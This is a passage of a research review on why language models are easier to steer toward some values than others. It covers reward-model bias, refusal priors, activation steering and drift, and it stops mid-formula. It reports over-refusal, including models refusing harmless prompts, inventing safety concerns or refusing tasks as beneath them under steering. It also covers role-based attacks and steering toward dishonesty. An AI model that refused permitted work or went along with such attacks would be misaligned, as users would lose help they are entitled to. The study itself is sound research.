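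Elasticity predicts that a model's values move more easily toward whatever its pretraining text favoured. These experiments don't establish that, because the favourable trait was always trained first and its opposite second. Reversing the order would have shown whether models return to what pretraining favoured or whether any recent training is easy to undo. The theorem also assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It depends, too, on an assumed distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues list as the main limitation of their theory.

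Later work suggests that dataset size is only part of the explanation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a driving force from the new data opposed by a rebound force, whose strength depends on how narrow the target distribution is. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tuned two aligned models on different selections of 3,000 harmless examples. Examples with the largest gradients left the models closer to their pretrained versions than examples with moderate gradients did. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 with the largest gradients and 0.18 with moderate ones. Dataset size can't explain this difference, because every selection had the same number of examples.

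The large-gradient examples were often tasks with short answers, which clash with an aligned model's wordy style. Some of the apparent return to pretraining may therefore be a change in format rather than values. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients of these examples pointed back toward the pretrained weights, and found modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers.

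Elasticity seems to conflict with Bhatia and colleagues' experiments and Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, which both provide evidence that SFT largely determines a model's behaviour. Resistance from pretraining was evidently too weak to stop SFT from changing those models.

Both accounts could still be right, because a stance can be easy to set and easy to lose. Neither group tested how quickly the new behaviour would disappear under opposing training. Bhatia and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset, may show a rebound. SFT on WildChat had made answers on immigration much more neutral, and preference optimisation then lowered the neutral share by 10 to 17 points. But this may be only because UltraFeedback's responses are more opinionated. In the same runs, support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, so ordinary preference data does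 not always have little effect.

### Reward models with leanings of their own

A bias in the reward can make the log-odds shifts unequal, which the penalty can't do. Suppose the preference labels should produce a reward gap of 1 in whichever direction they favour, but the reward model adds 0.2 to every response that expresses independence. With β = 0.5, labels that favour independence shift the log-odds by 1.2/0.5, or 2.4, while labels that favour security shift them by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

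Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so such a bias could come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

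The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama. Communion words therefore outnumbered agency words in both groups, though by less in the Llama-based models.

The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after instruction tuning. To test whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the difference narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the difference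 took roughly 100,000 pairs.

Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others even after training on 100,000 preference pairs. Two models from another group kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model. Closing the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models would not prove that either was unbiased, because they could share a leaning.

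One-word answers are a narrow test, and the contrast between agency and communion differs from the one between independence and security. Two other studies point in a similar direction with different methods. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied a model of polite human speech to language models during training. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects on value trade-offs than the feedback dataset or the alignment method. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested reward models on value profiles from the World Values Survey. The reward models systematically preferred responses that fit secular profiles focused on self-expression, and tended to prioritise a response's style over its values.

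A biased reward model would affect PPO more directly than DPO, which doesn't use one. Christian and colleagues point out that the base model can influence PPO-style training in two ways, through the reference model and through the reward. None of these studies used the reward models to train a language model in both directions and compare the shifts, so we don't know how large the resulting asymmetry is.

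Developers can also try to make the balance between values adjustable by training one model to follow whatever weighting of two rewards the user requests. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* studied this approach for helpfulness and harmlessness and found two obstacles. Conflicting gradients fragmented the model's behaviour across the weightings, and a weighted sum of rewards could not reach some possible compromises. Where a compromise is unreachable, gradually changing the weighting may have little effect at first and then suddenly switch the model from favouring one value to favouring the other.

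## Safety training and the tendency to refuse

A model asked to choose between two values can also decline to choose. Developers deliberately train models to decline harmful requests, and this training produces a refusal prior, a readiness to decline before considering the details. The prior can make a model seem harder to steer toward one value if attempts to steer it that way look more like harmful requests.

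A tendency to refuse makes a model easier to steer toward one value than another only if the model refuses more often when steered toward one of them. If it refuses equally often in both directions, it gives fewer answers, but the log-odds between the two values don't change. For example, an assistant might advise parents on whether to check a teenager's phone, and the company that runs it could tell it to favour the teenager's independence or the family's security. The assistant may refuse more often when told to favour security, because advice on reading someone else's messages resembles what a stalker might ask for, while advice on respecting privacy doesn't resemble anything dangerous.

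### How refusals spread to harmless requests

A small amount of refusal data is enough to produce this effect. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for prompts that only look harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process, also rose above 20%. During part of training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even ordinary prompts, such as a question about hurricanes, reached about 10%.

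The spread happens because all prompts share the same weights. Training a model to refuse prompt x also changes its probability of refusing another prompt, x′, roughly in proportion to their similarity:

change in probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly two prompts affect the network's weights. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful and harmless-looking prompts and stayed high throughout training, so ordinary SFT did not teach the models to separate them.

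Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training prompts and removed only the harm. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, for example, became a request to open the cabinet legally. They then measured how often a version of Llama 3 that initially refused very little would refuse these harmless prompts after SFT:

| Harmless prompt | Before SFT | SFT on refusals only | SFT with ordinary examples at 80% of the weight |
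|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Most details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The effect weakened as the prompts became less like the originals. In another comparison, a model trained with about 22,000 ordinary examples refused 96% of school maths problems. When the researchers replaced those examples with 248 harmless prompts based on the harmful ones, the rate fell to 1%, though the model also refused somewhat fewer harmful requests. These small experiments used a lot of refusal training, so they explain the mechanism but don't indicate how often commercial models refuse.

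Models can still refuse harmless prompts after training on correct answers to similar ones. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, analysed why. Let m be the log of the probability of refusing a harmless prompt divided by the probability of answering it helpfully. A small training step on harmful prompts changes m by approximately:

η · (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

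Here η is the step size, g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients for refusing the harmless prompt and for helping with it. If g_harm is more closely aligned with the refusal gradient than with the helping gradient, each step makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless prompt. The researchers found this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful prompts also resembled one another, so their effects added up, while those from harmless prompts were more scattered.

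All three papers classify prompts by harmfulness, not by the value they express. The idea that refusals spread further toward one value than toward its opposite is still a hypothesis.

### What a failed push can look like

An open refusal usually contains what *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) calls a refusal statement and a rationale. In a steering test, an open refusal results in a missing answer. If a model is more inclined to refuse when steered in one direction than in the other, that direction will have more missing answers.

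A neutral non-answer discusses the question without taking a side, so on a five-point scale it becomes a "neutral" that pulls the average toward the middle. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts such answers as refusals, whereas Bućan and colleagues distinguish them from refusals. Bućan and colleagues' software originally recorded unreadable answers as neutral, but correcting this moved their main averages by at most 0.124 percentage points because few answers were missing. In their small pilot with a prompt that explicitly allowed refusal, DeepSeek refused only 5 of 420 questions, with no clear difference between directions.

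In softened compliance, the model argues for the requested side but adds caveats or counterarguments. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured this in five large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When asked for one side of a political question, the models volunteered opposing perspectives in 27% to 42% of cases and refused in 1% to 10%. A forced-choice test would not detect the softening because the model still picks the requested option, but graders reading free text could detect a weaker shift.

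A model that lacks the ability to express a value may still give answers, but they will be generic, inconsistent or wrong. The clearest sign that the ability is missing is that a copy of the model without safety training fails in the same way, but few steering studies include such a copy.

### Refusals in recent models

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has become rare in some commercial models. Anthropic reported very low rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and in July it placed Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. But companies also add classifiers, separate programs that block certain requests. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless uses because the model's greater hacking ability required a wider safety margin. As Timoneda points out, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model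 or one of these added layers produced a given response.

Political refusals vary much more between systems. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems. In each conversation, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT answered everyone and mirrored their views, while Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, though it did not take the conservatives' side.

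All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, and Timoneda concludes from this that political restraint is "a policy, not a missing capacity". The pizza conversations show that the systems can agree with a user, but not that they can argue competently about abortion. Claude's answers to conservative users are better evidence of capacity, because Claude declined to answer the same question for other users.

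Llama 3.1 8B has the opposite pattern. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that the model refused 34.6% of political questions when the accompanying profile suggested a conservative, 1.6 times the rate for liberal profiles. Its refusal rate also varied by race, at 43% for Indigenous profiles and 25% to 31% for every other racial group.

The measured refusal rate also depends on whether researchers count topics or conversations. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested each political topic with three user personas. Llama 4 Maverick refused all three on 7.9% of topics but refused in 29.8% of conversations, because it often refused one persona and answered another on the same topic. A test with a single persona would miss this inconsistency.

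A higher refusal rate for one kind of request could simply mean that those requests are more harmful. To limit this problem, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) paired 58 political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. Steering studies could use similar matching, so that pushing a model to "favour security" or to "favour independence" leads to requests that look about equally risky.

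Refusals cannot explain every asymmetry. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that models that almost always answered were easier to steer toward some values than others. Safety training could still have affected the direction of those answers, but so could gaps in the training data.

### Role-playing villains

Fiction gives a model a legitimate reason to express bad values. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models play characters at four moral levels, from Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon. They selected 800 characters, 200 at each level, from 325 scenes. Each prompt told the model it was an expert actor and supplied a character profile and a scene. A language model then listed the inconsistencies in the performance and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for a character was:

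S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the ratings, M is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character spoke. The average scores were:

| Moral level | Score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The decline was similar whether the prompt used the first or third person, and letting models reason first did not improve their portrayals of villains.

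Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones, and deceit, hypocrisy and selfishness were among the most heavily penalised traits in villains. Claude models, which Yi and colleagues regard as strongly safety-trained, also ranked much lower at playing villains than in general chat.

Some of the details fit this explanation poorly. The largest drop, 0.43, came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put themselves first but aren't necessarily malicious. The further drop to villains was only 0.09, although a refusal prior against harmful content should matter most there. Among the ten most common traits, loyalty had the highest penalty in villains, at 3.74, compared with 3.33 for cruelty. (Only 23 villains were loyal, so the loyalty figure is less certain.) The Claude models' decline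 was not unusual either. From paragons to villains, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 without reasoning and 0.67 with it, while Grok 4 Fast's fell by 0.72 and 0.75.

A plausible alternative is that models lack the skill to write villains. Villains made up only 2.6% of the 54,591 character portrayals in the source collection, and if they are similarly rare in training text, models have had few examples to learn from. Manipulation is also hard to write, because the character has to conceal a motive that the reader can still detect. In one scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the battle of wits with insults and physical threats. Excessive gentleness from safety training doesn't seem to explain that result, although Yi and colleagues suggest that guardrails may suppress deception more than aggression.

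The study compared finished models, so it can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require training copies of one base model with and without safety data, and with and without extra villain dialogue. A helpful assistant also probably starts out closer to Valjean than to Joffrey, which may explain some of the decline. The experiment also doesn't show how well models sustain such roles over a long conversation. Reani and colleagues' test of harmful personas is more relevant to that question.

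### Refusal as a sign of missing ability

*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) argues that even an open refusal may come from a lack of ability. Kabir put 126 political questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and told them to answer as a liberal or as a conservative. Gemma adopted both personas readily, but Llama often refused the conservative one, especially on contentious social topics.

Activation steering produced the same contrast. Steering toward conservatism made Gemma answer more conservatively, but mostly made Llama refuse more often. When Kabir steered different layers in both directions, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, while Llama's stayed between 80% and 96%.

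Kabir then used sparse autoencoders to count the features that political statements activated inside each model. On average, a statement activated 7.3 times as many in Gemma as in Llama. Gemma's refusal rate had been negligible, but it rose sharply on most topics when Kabir switched off 71 political features in the model. Kabir concludes that a model refuses when it lacks the features to reason from a viewpoint.

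The last experiment is the strongest evidence because it tested the effect of changing the model. It shows that switching off political features can cause refusals in Gemma, but not that Llama refuses for the same reason. Switching off 71 unrelated features would show whether that also causes refusals. The feature counts are weaker evidence, since they depend on the autoencoders, and the one for Llama came from the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version Kabir tested. A shortage of conservative features also wouldn't explain why, in *Framing the Narrative*, the same Llama model refused most often when questions included Indigenous profiles.

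Refusals may result from a missing ability combined with safety training. With its political features switched off, Gemma often gave generic safety responses, which it presumably learned in training. If a model can't construct a conservative argument, safety training may make refusal its most likely response.

### Measuring steerability when answers are missing

Refusals create selection bias, because the questions a model answers are not a random sample of those it receives. Suppose the company tests its phone assistant 100 times in each direction. Under the independence instruction, the assistant answers 90 times, and 72 of the answers favour independence. Under the security instruction, it answers 60 times, and 48 favour security. The result depends on how the company treats the refusals:

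| Treatment of refusals | Independence | Security | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Count each as neutral, or half a success | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| Count each as a failure | 72% | 48% | 24 points |

The first row describes how the assistant behaves when it answers, and the last describes what the company gets, whether or not the refusals are justified. Both are correct, but reporting only the first would hide the asymmetry.

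Benchmark testers faced a similar choice with Claude Fable 5, which handed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, which covered about 8% of tasks in its main index. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores with the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

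None of these methods reveals how the model would have answered, but researchers can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest success rates that the missing answers allow. If all 10 missing independence answers had failed, the success rate would be 72%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 82%. With 40 missing answers, the security rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The independence rate minus the security rate therefore lies between 72 − 88 = −16 points and 82 − 48 = +34 points, so these data can't establish which value the model would favour if it always answered.

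An extra assumption narrows the range. Lee bounds, a method from economics that Timoneda also uses, would assume here that the assistant answers under the independence instruction whenever it would answer the same question under the security instruction. Of the 90 independence answers, 60 then concern questions it answers either way, and the other 30 concern questions it answers only under the independence instruction. Nobody knows which 30 these are, so the calculation considers both extremes:

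- If all 30 were successes, 42 of the remaining 60 were successes, or 70%.
- If the 30 included all 18 failures, all of the remaining 60 were successes, or 100%.

The security rate on those questions is 80%, so the difference lies between −10 and +20 points. This range is narrower, but it covers only questions that the assistant answers in both directions. The assumption could also be wrong, because the independence instruction might trigger refusals of its own, for example when a teenager wants to meet a stranger.

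Asking the same questions in both directions lets researchers check this assumption and directly compare the questions that the model answers both times. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, does something similar by recalculating its bias measure for pairs of prompts where neither response refuses or rejects the premise. This leaves out pairs in which the wording determined whether the model answered, so studies also need to report the share of one-sided refusals. That share was 12.2% for Qwen3.5-397B and zero for Gemma-4-31B.

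Without extra assumptions, the width of the range is the sum of the two refusal rates, which is 10 + 40 = 50 points in the phone example. In the pilot by Bućan and colleagues, DeepSeek refused 1.2% of the time overall. If an assistant refused at that rate in each direction, the range would be 2.4 points wide, too narrow for missing answers to create or hide a large asymmetry.

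## Steering inside the network

A prompt that names a value can trigger a refusal or a reaction to its wording, which makes it hard to tell how far the model's values moved. Activation steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Reversing a steering vector's sign changes the activations by the same amount in the opposite direction. The effects of the two changes can still differ, and how they differ helps locate the source of the asymmetry.

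### From examples to a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer reads a list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its results to it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the list may have 3,584 entries. A steering vector is another list of the same length.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built such vectors for Schwartz's ten values in three small open models. They gave each model 26,334 real user queries, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed a value, such as security, and those that did not. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

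v = average when the value is expressed − average when it is not

To steer the model, they replaced each activation h at one layer with h + mv, where m is the steering strength. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2). Then v, the first average minus the second, would be (2, −1). With m = 1, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (4, 1), and with m = −1 it becomes (0, 3). The later layers then process the altered activation as usual.

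A vector averaged over thousands of answers can still contain more than the value, although averaging should cancel differences in topic and style. Han and colleagues extracted a second set of vectors from answers written under a system prompt that named the value. On a six-point questionnaire, the vectors from unprompted answers raised scores by 1.74 on average, and those from prompted answers by 2.21. The researchers then removed whatever the two vectors for each value had in common. The remainder of the prompted vectors still raised scores by 1.62, compared with 0.47 for the remainder of the unprompted ones. The prompted remainder also strengthened instruction-following in unrelated tests. A vector that appears to carry a value may therefore work partly by making the model more likely to follow instructions. Subtracting it might then weaken instruction-following and have little effect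 on the value.

### Why reversing the sign need not reverse the behaviour

These vectors point from answers without a value to answers with it. Subtracting the security vector moves the model away from security, but the examples don't determine what it moves toward. It could favour independence or pleasure, or just give vaguer advice. A vector built by contrasting security texts with self-direction texts points toward security in one direction and self-direction in the other.

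Even then, the later layers may not respond in a straight line. For a weak push on a smooth network, the change in log-odds is approximately:

change = am + cm²

Reversing the sign of m reverses am but leaves cm² unchanged. Steerability is therefore am + cm² in one direction and am − cm² in the other, a difference of 2cm². With a = 1 and c = 0.2, steering at strength 1 moves the model by 1.2 one way and 0.8 the other. At strength 0.5, the shifts are 0.55 and 0.45, so the average effect is half as large and the asymmetry a quarter as large. This kind of asymmetry should therefore almost vanish under weak steering, which researchers can check by testing several strengths.

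The second term resembles the shared reaction to a topic that may explain GPT-5.2's backfires in the audit by Blandfort and colleagues. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which steering in opposite directions produced opposite stated attitudes but could lead to refusals either way. The steering vector represents how much Gemma 3 27B prefers a task. When it was subtracted, the model refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. When it was added, the model sometimes refused work as beneath it.

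### What happens as the push gets stronger

Bigelow and colleagues fitted activation steering with a straight line in log-odds, using one slope for both directions. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this formula to strong steering. They tested two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, on psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. The log-odds rose roughly linearly with steering strength at first, then flattened.

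They explain the bend by supposing that a model's usual activations occupy a limited region, and that the later layers can't reliably process activations far outside it. Their formula is:

log-odds = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−p)

The first bracket is the straight line. D is a decay factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as steering moves the activations out of their usual region. D peaks at m₀, L sets how far the activations can move before D falls noticeably, and p sets how steeply it then falls. These three constants have separate values for positive and negative pushes, so the formula allows steering to behave differently in each direction.

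In a hypothetical case, α is 1, p is ½, L is 4 toward security and 16 toward independence, and the other constants are zero. The shifts in log-odds would be:

| Steering strength | Toward security | Toward independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 3.58 |

The two directions are almost equal under weak steering, but at strength 8 the model moves nearly twice as far toward independence.

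The formula fitted the measured curves closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most cases (1 would be a perfect fit). But it has nine adjustable constants, enough to fit many smooth curves. Xu and colleagues allowed for the asymmetry, rather than deriving it, because Miehling and colleagues had reported that models are more steerable in some directions than others, a result that partly reflects the models' baselines. Fitting the same curves with one set of decay constants for both directions would show how much the second set improves the fit.

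The experiments also suggest why a developer can't always fix a weak response by steering harder. The model was most likely to give a coherent, relevant answer when steering strength was near zero, and less likely as steering grew stronger in either direction. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they scaled up small changes to the model's weights, so the same limit may apply to some forms of further training.

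### The assistant's place among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined where a chat model's default character lies inside the network. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the average activations for the default assistant minus the average for the roles the models fully adopted.

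The roles differed most along a dimension that ran from analysts and reviewers at one end to bards and ghosts at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme roles at the ends, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the analysts' end. On each of the next nine dimensions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The model's baseline is therefore skewed inside the network too, with far more room to move away from the assistant character than further toward it.

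Steering moderately away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, unsteered Qwen answered that it was Qwen. Steered away, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Llama and Gemma invented nonhuman identities more often than Qwen did, and under strong steering both wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests attached to a role, which had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering. Steering away raised that rate only slightly, perhaps because it was already so high.

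Part of this axis may predate preference tuning. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from two tuned models, then used it to steer the corresponding base models as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant led to continuations that described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that later training moves a model toward this region but "only loosely tethers" it there.

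They also tested a form of steering that raised an activation's position on the axis to a threshold if it fell below it, and otherwise left the activation alone. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability tests.

The Assistant Axis could affect a trade-off between two legitimate values, though it is not itself such a trade-off. This could happen if the characters who typically express one of the values are unlike the assistant. Steering toward that value would then also have to move the model out of its default character. Measuring the angle between a value vector and the Assistant Axis would show how much the two overlap.

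### The same push under two personas

Gilg and colleagues offered Gemma pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which one it chose to complete. From these choices they calculated a score for each task, then found the direction in the activations that best predicted the scores. Adding a vector in this direction to the activations at one task's tokens, and subtracting it at the other's, moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99%.

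When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks, subtracting the vector had a much larger effect than adding it. At sufficient strength, subtracting it made the model avoid the task almost every time. Adding it left the chance of choosing the task near 50%, which was also the average without steering because they steered each task in turn. The ceiling at 100% can't explain this difference, since the average had room to move 50 points in either direction.

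Raising one internal score has less effect than lowering the other, although the effects would be equal if the choice depended only on the difference between the scores. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the scores saturate because the default assistant already rates most harmless tasks highly, leaving little room to raise them. When they gave the model the persona of Damien Kross, a sadist who dislikes constructive tasks, the same vector at the same strength raised the choice probability above 70% on the same pairs, so the limit must depend on the persona. Under the default assistant, pairs that included a harmful task showed almost no asymmetry, which also fits the saturation account.

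If values work the same way, an assistant that already rates independence highly might barely respond to a further push toward it, even on questions where its answers look neutral because it recommends the steady job half the time. But this experiment measured preferences between tasks rather than values, and the steering method has worked on only one model. In a small pilot with Qwen 3.5 122B, the researchers could predict the model's preferences even more accurately, but steering changed its choices by only 6 points, compared with 94 for Gemma.

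### Steering toward English

Language offers a cleaner test of the effect of data imbalance than values do, because most large training sets contain much more English than Chinese or Spanish, and a text's language is easier to identify than the value it expresses. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used translated sentence pairs to find the direction that best separated two languages at each layer, then steered models both ways along it. Steering strength was measured in units of the average distance between the two languages, so that it was equal in both directions. An output counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and didn't repeat itself too much.

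Across the layers and strengths tested, steering toward English succeeded more often than steering away from it in all eight comparisons that involved English. The largest gap was in Qwen 3.5 9B, where 82.5% of outputs succeeded toward English and 6.6% toward Chinese. The scoring may exaggerate this gap because it measures the share of Chinese characters, so text in any other script could count as a success toward English. The Spanish comparisons used a language classifier instead, and the asymmetry remained. In Qwen 3.5 2B, 44.7% of outputs succeeded toward English and 23.2% toward Spanish.

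Two further results suggest that English is a default. Neither direction between Chinese and Spanish had a consistent advantage. When Srivastav removed the language component from the last layer of the 2B model while it was answering in Chinese, the share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to 18%, mostly because the model went back to English.

Uneven training data would produce this pattern, but the study didn't vary the data, so other causes remain possible. Values also differ from languages in that one piece of career advice can give some weight to both security and independence, while a sentence is usually in one language. English text covers nearly every subject, whereas a value may appear mainly in certain contexts. The political evidence doesn't fit a simple rule that more data makes steering easier. Open training datasets lean left, yet large models moved further under right-wing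 personas. The models' starting points explain only part of this difference. Prompts may also work differently from vectors. The language study makes data imbalance a more plausible cause of asymmetry, but we can't use it to predict which value a model will move toward more easily.

### Opposed values are not mirror images

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether security and self-direction are exact opposites inside the network, in which case pushing toward one would always push away from the other. Using their 20-value version of Schwartz's circle, they steered a model toward each value in turn and measured how often it then chose answers that expressed each of the others.

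With vectors built from average differences, steering toward one value raised the scores of compatible values and lowered those of opposed ones, as the theory predicts. These scores are relative. Some vectors have stronger effects overall and some values are easier to promote, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change. A negative score for self-direction under security steering means that self-direction did worse than those averages would predict, though its raw score could still have risen.

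The vectors for opposed values were far from exact opposites. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. In the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B, the average similarity was about 0.39 higher between related values than between opposed values. The gap would have been 2 if related values had matched perfectly and opposed values had been exact opposites. In the instruction-tuned version, the gap fell to 0.26 with the standard extraction method but barely changed with a variant that uses sparse autoencoders. Instruction tuning may therefore weaken the opposition between values, though the size of the change depends on how researchers extract the vectors.

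Part of the mismatch may arise because the contrasting answers in this dataset were value-neutral, so each vector captures the presence of one value and not its conflict with another. Methods that train a vector to produce the desired answers, instead of averaging activations, promoted the target value nearly as well. One raised the rate of value-aligned answers by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the standard method. But the vectors they produced had almost no relation to Schwartz's circle and affected other values much less predictably. A company that used one to promote security couldn't assume that the model would then give less weight to independence.

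### Steerability after each stage of training

The Olmo 3 family makes it possible to compare internal steering across training stages, because the Allen Institute publishes the intermediate models. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trained small adjustable changes to a model's weights so that a setting of +1 and a setting of −1 would shift its activations in opposite directions, toward honesty or dishonesty. The test used the DailyDilemmas benchmark. The score, out of 100, rewards answers that flip in the intended direction and penalises wrong flips and flips on unrelated questions. It was zero for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and for the six models trained from it the scores were:

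| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

The score fell after DPO in both versions, then fell further in Instruct, whose training includes explicit safety data, but rose in Think, whose training concentrates on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Clark suggests that safety training adds filters near the output while reasoning training preserves flexibility. The evidence is a correlation across seven models whose training differed in many ways. The scores are also low. Repeating the method with different random starting points typically changes a score by 5 to 7 points, about as much as the largest gap in the table, so the pattern could be noise.

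Because the score combines both directions, the table doesn't measure asymmetry. Elsewhere in the paper, steering against learned behaviour often damaged the text sooner than steering with it. But in about 500 runs on several models, only 8% of questions had an asymmetry whose direction stayed the same across random starting points. For most questions, the easier direction depended on the particular run rather than on a stable property of the model. Qwen 3 models were an exception, with a consistent overall bias toward dishonesty of 0.9 to 2.3 in log-odds. Researchers who train a steering method need to repeat the training before they attribute an asymmetry to the model.

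### What internal evidence adds

When a model barely responds to an instruction to express a value, its answers alone often don't show whether it can express that value. Internal steering can help, because a model that moves toward the value under steering but not under prompting does have the ability.

In Clark's example from Olmo 3 Think, telling the model to be honest or dishonest lowered its honesty score in both cases, from 0.3 to −0.4 in log-odds. Internal steering moved the score in opposite directions, from zero to 0.6 or to −0.2. The same steering also moved the score for correct answers to maths questions, from 0.1 to 0.7 or to −0.3, so it may have changed something more general than honesty. Without the maths result, the honesty scores would suggest that the model can move both ways and that the prompts set off some other reaction.

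Controls are therefore as important inside the network as for prompts. The most useful control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, which shows how much of the effect would come from any disturbance of that size. In one of Srivastav's tests, the language vector made 99% of the output's characters Chinese, while a random vector made only 3% Chinese. In a study of values, researchers could subtract the random vector's effect from the effects measured in both directions.

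A model may not depend on a vector that can steer it. Adding the preference vector to Gemma's activations could control its choices almost completely, but when Gilg and colleagues removed the vector, Gemma still made the same choice 98% to 99% of the time. Gemma can evidently reach the same decision in other ways. Removing one vector for a value that nobody chose might therefore leave the model's leaning toward that value intact, and a developer would have to retest its behaviour to find out.

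## Return to the default over a long conversation

Steering tests usually measure a single reply, but people often discuss a big decision over many messages. A careers assistant instructed to favour security may recommend the steady job at first, then drift back toward independence by the tenth message. This drift could be faster under an instruction to favour one value than under an instruction to favour the other. If so, a model that responds equally to both instructions on the first turn would still end the conversation closer to its default value.

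### Two reasons a push can fade

An early instruction may lose influence as the conversation grows. The model may also drift back toward its default values, so that steering toward those values lasts longer than steering against them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a version of the second idea, in which a model with no human partner settles into the character that training reinforced most.

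Both causes lead back to the baseline, but they differ in their predictions about speed. Let x be the distance from the baseline in log-odds, and suppose a push keeps a fraction λ of its effect from one turn to the next:

x(next turn) = λ · x(this turn)

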